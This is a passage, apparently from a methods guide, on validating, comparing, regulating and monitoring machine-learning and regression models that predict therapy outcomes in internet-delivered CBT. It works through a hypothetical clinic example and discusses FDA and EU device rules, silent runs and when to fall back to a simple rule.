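Trials can't realistically detect very small differences between models. The complex model in the invented clinic identifies four more failures per 1,000 patients than the regression. If adapted treatment prevents about 43% of the failures it targets, as in the insomnia trial, using the complex model would prevent fewer than two additional failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly a million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

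### Predictions that change the outcomes they forecast

When therapists act on a prediction, they can change whether it comes true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to use less radiotherapy on dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner without it, which fits the model's predictions, so the model's AUC stays high or even rises.

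The insomnia data show how much accuracy can rise or fall. The table applies three policies to the 102 at-risk patients and leaves the other 149 unchanged. The first two rows use failure rates from the trial, and the third assumes that 80% of at-risk patients fail if they lose their support.

| Policy for at-risk patients | Failures among all 251 patients | Balanced accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
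| Standard treatment | 99 | 71% |
| Adapted treatment | 71 | 58% |
| Less support (invented) | 116 | 78% |

The rule appears least accurate under the policy that helps patients most, because that policy prevents many of the failures the rule predicts. A manager who judged tools only by accuracy would withdraw one that had prevented 28 failures and might keep one that had caused 17.

Calibration can mislead in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model stays calibrated after a service starts using it only if the service changes no one's treatment or changes treatment only where this makes no difference to outcomes. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. The proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the service previously treated everyone or no one.

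The conclusion is too strong for a service that wants to save time. In the Stockholm tool that Bjurner and colleagues describe, therapists spend less time on patients with a green prediction. If those patients do just as well with less support, the model's calibration stays the same, but therapists have more time for other patients.

A drop in the same tool's AUC could mean that it is helping patients or harming them. The AUC tends to drop if extra support means fewer patients with red predictions fail, but also if reduced support means more patients with green predictions fail.

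Comparing outcomes before and after a service introduces a model is unreliable, because staff, patients and other policies may change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomized trials, in which only some caregivers have access to the model. Hisler and colleagues used this design.

Bjurner and colleagues randomized both therapists and 401 patients, and kept both groups unaware of which condition they were in. They mainly compare how much symptoms fall among at-risk patients with and without the tool. They plan to measure the model's accuracy only in the control group, where therapists can't act on the predictions because they never see them. The trial has no group whose therapists receive colour-coded predictions from a simple regression, so a benefit would show that acting on predictions helps, but not that machine learning was needed to make them.

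## Deciding whether to use the model, reporting the result and watching it afterwards

After validation, a service can use the complex model, use the simple one, use neither or gather more data. It should first check that forecasts improve the decision, because a complex model can beat a regression that is no better than treating every patient alike.

| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Use neither | Neither model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone the same way, or the service has no effective help to offer the patients it flags |
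| Use the simple model | It improves the decision, and the confidence interval for the complex model's extra gain lies below the smallest worthwhile gain |
| Use the complex model | The interval lies above the smallest worthwhile gain, no important group of patients gets worse forecasts, and staff can check the output |
| Gather more data | The interval includes the smallest worthwhile gain; the service uses the simple model in the meantime |

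Running costs help determine the smallest worthwhile gain. They include retraining, monitoring, certification and any sensors that patients have to wear.

Chance inflates the share of patients whose forecasts seem to get worse. If a model lowered every patient's error by 0.05 points, but limited test data added noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each measured gain, about 31% of patients would appear worse off. Comparing errors in groups chosen in advance, such as patients with severe symptoms, is more informative.

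Explainability matters most when therapists can overrule a forecast. A therapist whose patient has just been bereaved needs to know whether the forecast already reflects the effect on the patient's symptoms. With a regression on two symptom scores, the therapist can see this at once. That is a good reason to prefer the regression when two models are about equally accurate, but not when the regression misses many more treatment failures.

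### One clinic's results and verdict

In a hypothetical example, an ICBT clinic tests two models on its latest 1,200 patients, 480 of whom had treatment that failed. One model is a regression that uses the pre-treatment and week-four scores, and the other is a random forest that uses 40 further variables. Therapists have time to adapt treatment for 440 patients, so each model flags the 440 with the highest predicted risk.

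| | Regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 440 flagged patients | 320 | 338 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 78% |

Flagging 440 patients at random would find about 176 failures, so the regression is clearly useful if adapted treatment works.

The forest finds 50 failures that the regression misses, but misses 32 that the regression finds. Those 32 patients would lose extra help if the clinic chose the forest. Overall, the forest finds 18 more failures, with a standard error of about √(50 + 32), or 9. That is 15 more per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to 30.

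The clinic treats 1,000 patients a year, and the forest would take 150 more staff hours a year than the regression. In the insomnia trial, adapting treatment took 69 minutes per patient and prevented about 43% of failures. At that rate, the clinic could use the 150 hours to adapt treatment for 130 more patients. If 30% of them would otherwise fail, this would prevent about 17 of 39 failures. The forest would identify 15 more patients who would otherwise fail, and adapting their treatment would prevent only about 6 failures. Even if it identified 30 more, adapting their treatment would prevent only about 13.

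The smallest worthwhile gain is therefore 39 more failures found per 1,000 patients, which is above the whole interval. The clinic should use the regression and spend the hours saved on patients, even though the forest's lead is statistically significant. If the forest took only 50 extra hours, the smallest worthwhile gain would be 13, which is inside the interval, so the clinic would need more data.

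### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, including regression models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging such studies, with 16 questions about how well researchers built a model and 18 about whether their estimate of its performance could be biased.

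| Topic | What a report should contain under TRIPOD+AI | What an assessor checks with PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or existing models | References to existing models; measures for comparing models "if relevant" | No question about it, though assessors name a comparator model when they define their purpose |
| Held-out data | How the team divided the data; how training and test data differ | Whether the team tested beyond the training data and avoided leakage |
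| Missing data | How the team handled them; reasons for leaving data out | Whether the team handled them appropriately |
| Calibration | All performance measures, with calibration as an example | Whether the measures were appropriate, with calibration and net benefit as examples |

Neither document requires a simple baseline, and Collins and colleagues state that their checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A team could complete the checklist and earn a rating of low risk of bias without revealing that its model predicts worse than the personal mean. The rating only means that the estimate of the model's performance is probably right, even if that performance is poor.

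Both glossaries describe test data as coming from different participants than the training data, although Moons and colleagues call this only the ideal. Using different participants suits predictions of therapy outcomes, but not an app tested on later days of data from its existing users. The app's validation report should explain why the participants overlap and how the team kept later answers out of the training data.

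In a useful report, the team goes beyond both documents by naming the strongest baseline and explaining how they chose it. They also give the baseline's error on the same patients and prompts, the model's gain with a confidence interval, and the results for patients whose forecasts got worse. A clinic buying a model can ask the vendor for these figures.

### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises clinicians is not a device. It must meet four conditions:

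1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, such as symptoms, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently.

Software that gives treatment recommendations directly to patients is a device, so this exemption does not cover an app that chooses exercises as treatment. Other policies may still exclude some low-risk products from enforcement.

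A tool for therapists has a better chance of avoiding FDA enforcement. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical information, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within 24 hours. By analogy, a week-four forecast of the therapy outcome might avoid enforcement, while a warning of a suicide attempt tomorrow would not. A colour that requires a therapist to phone the patient, as in the Stockholm tool, might count as directing the clinician's judgement.

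Whether software is regulated as a medical device also depends on the type of data it uses. Software that suggests follow-up options from a patient's average daily steps can be exempt, but software that analyses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration is a device. Adding watch data to a model can therefore bring regulatory requirements as well as technical work.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and by having the software point out missing or corrupted inputs. In one example, a program that ranks depression treatments by their results in past studies counts as a device because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. In the guidance, the FDA mentions separate development and validation data as good practice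 but does not ask for a comparison with a simple rule.

There is also no sign of a separate standard for digital mental health. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker on an app vendor's website, found no FDA guidance specific to the field by 29 September 2026, ten months after an FDA advisory committee had discussed generative AI for mental health. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The discussion paper could affect forecasts by language models, but not regressions or the recurrent networks that forecast mood scores.

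Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, leaving developers with one less source of advice about evidence. The decision-support guidance still refers readers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

### Rules in the European Union

In the EU, software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Device Regulation. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, almost all such software belongs in class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class, or higher. The developer of class IIa software needs approval from a notified body, an organization that certifies devices.

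The European Commission has proposed new classification rules. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, they are meant to keep software with little effect on patients out of the higher classes. Solicitors Journal expects little change in practice. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026).

AI software that needs a notified body's approval as a medical device is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing says lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for such devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets the European Commission limit these duties where medical device law already covers them to the same standard. The amended text in *AI Act Documents* gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed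 rules.

Developers still have to plan for both laws. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, warns that its members may need a new authorization under the AI Act and that the one-year postponement is too short to make up for earlier delays.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state that accuracy in the instructions. Device law requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Neither law specifically requires a comparison with a simple forecast, so a service has to set that requirement itself.

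### Silent running and limited use

In a silent run, the service calculates and stores forecasts for current patients, but no therapist or app acts on them. For each forecast, the log should record the time, the inputs available then, the model version and the baseline's forecast. A silent run can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as week-four questionnaires that often arrive a day after the therapist's weekly review.

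The length of the run depends on the number of outcomes needed. A rule of thumb is 100 to 200 treatment failures, so a clinic with a 40% failure rate needs 250 to 500 patients. If it treats 1,000 a year, reaching that number takes three to six months, and the final outcomes arrive eight weeks after the last week-four forecast. Normal safety procedures continue throughout. The service should also decide in advance whether an extreme forecast would justify telling a therapist.

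Limited use can begin with a few therapists, preferably chosen at random so that the service can compare their patients' outcomes with those of other therapists' patients. The chosen therapists see the forecasts and may overrule them, recording why. If they overrule half of the high-risk forecasts, the accuracy measured in the silent run is a poor guide to how much patients benefit. Collins and colleagues list a separate reporting guideline for this early stage, DECIDE-AI, which covers safety and how people use the system.

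The service should keep running the simple model for as long as it uses the complex one, and update both on the same schedule. This takes few resources and gives the service a tested forecast to fall back on.

### How treatment distorts later accuracy figures

Once forecasts guide treatment, comparing the two models' accuracy is biased against the model therapists follow, because adapting treatment prevents some of the failures it predicts. In the invented clinic, both models correctly predicted the same 288 failures, the forest alone predicted another 50 and the regression alone another 32. The next table assumes that therapists adapt treatment for every patient the model in use flags, and that this prevents 43% of those patients' failures.

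| Model in use | Failures the regression appears to find | Failures the forest appears to find |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (silent run) | 320 | 338 |
| Random forest | 196 | 193 |
| Regression | 182 | 214 |

Once the clinic uses the forest, the forest's lead of 18 over the regression becomes a deficit of 3, although neither model has changed. A patient who recovers because of the extra help counts as a false alarm for the forest. If only the regression flagged a patient, that patient gets no extra help and, if they don't recover, counts as a correct alarm for the regression. A clinic that always switched to the model with the better figures would therefore keep switching between the two.

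Retraining on these outcomes can do more harm. If the new model has no data on who received adapted treatment, it may associate high week-four scores with recovery and stop flagging patients who have them. The checklist by Collins and colleagues has an item on which treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, and this item matters more once a model is in use.

A fair comparison needs some patients whose treatment does not depend on either model. If adapted treatment is known to help, withholding it from high-risk patients is hard to justify. Randomizing only patients whose predicted risk is close to the threshold is easier to defend, because the clinic considers both choices about equally good for them. This tests calibration near the threshold, where small errors change decisions, but not accuracy across all patients. An app can instead use a simple rule for a random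 share of its choices.

### When to return to the simple rule

The service should set its limits before limited use begins and name someone who can switch the model off.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One patient's inputs are missing, late or out of range | Use the simple rule for that patient |
| A questionnaire, sensor or software version changes | Use the simple rule for everyone until the model passes a new silent run |
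| The share of patients flagged leaves its expected range | Look for the cause, and switch to the simple rule if nobody finds it by a set date |
| Unflagged patients fail more often than predicted | Restore any support that the service had reduced, then switch to the simple rule |
| Among randomized patients, the interval for the gain over the baseline falls below the smallest worthwhile gain | Return to the simple rule for good |

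The share of patients flagged is useful because it is available months before the outcomes. In the invented clinic, about 83 patients reach week four each month and the model normally flags 37% of them, so the number flagged should be between 22 and 39 in about 95% of months. If a number outside that range triggers a warning, chance alone would cause a false one roughly every 20 months. Treatment given after a forecast cannot distort this count, provided the model makes only one forecast per patient.

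A rise in failures among unflagged patients is harder to interpret. The model may have become less accurate, the reduced support may be harming patients, or the clinic may be admitting people with more severe problems. Restoring support is a sensible first step in all three cases.

The simple rule can fail for the same reason as the complex model. If the clinic changes its symptom questionnaire, a regression on the old scores is no longer reliable either. Therapists should then return to ordinary care without forecasts until the clinic has tested the regression on the new scores.
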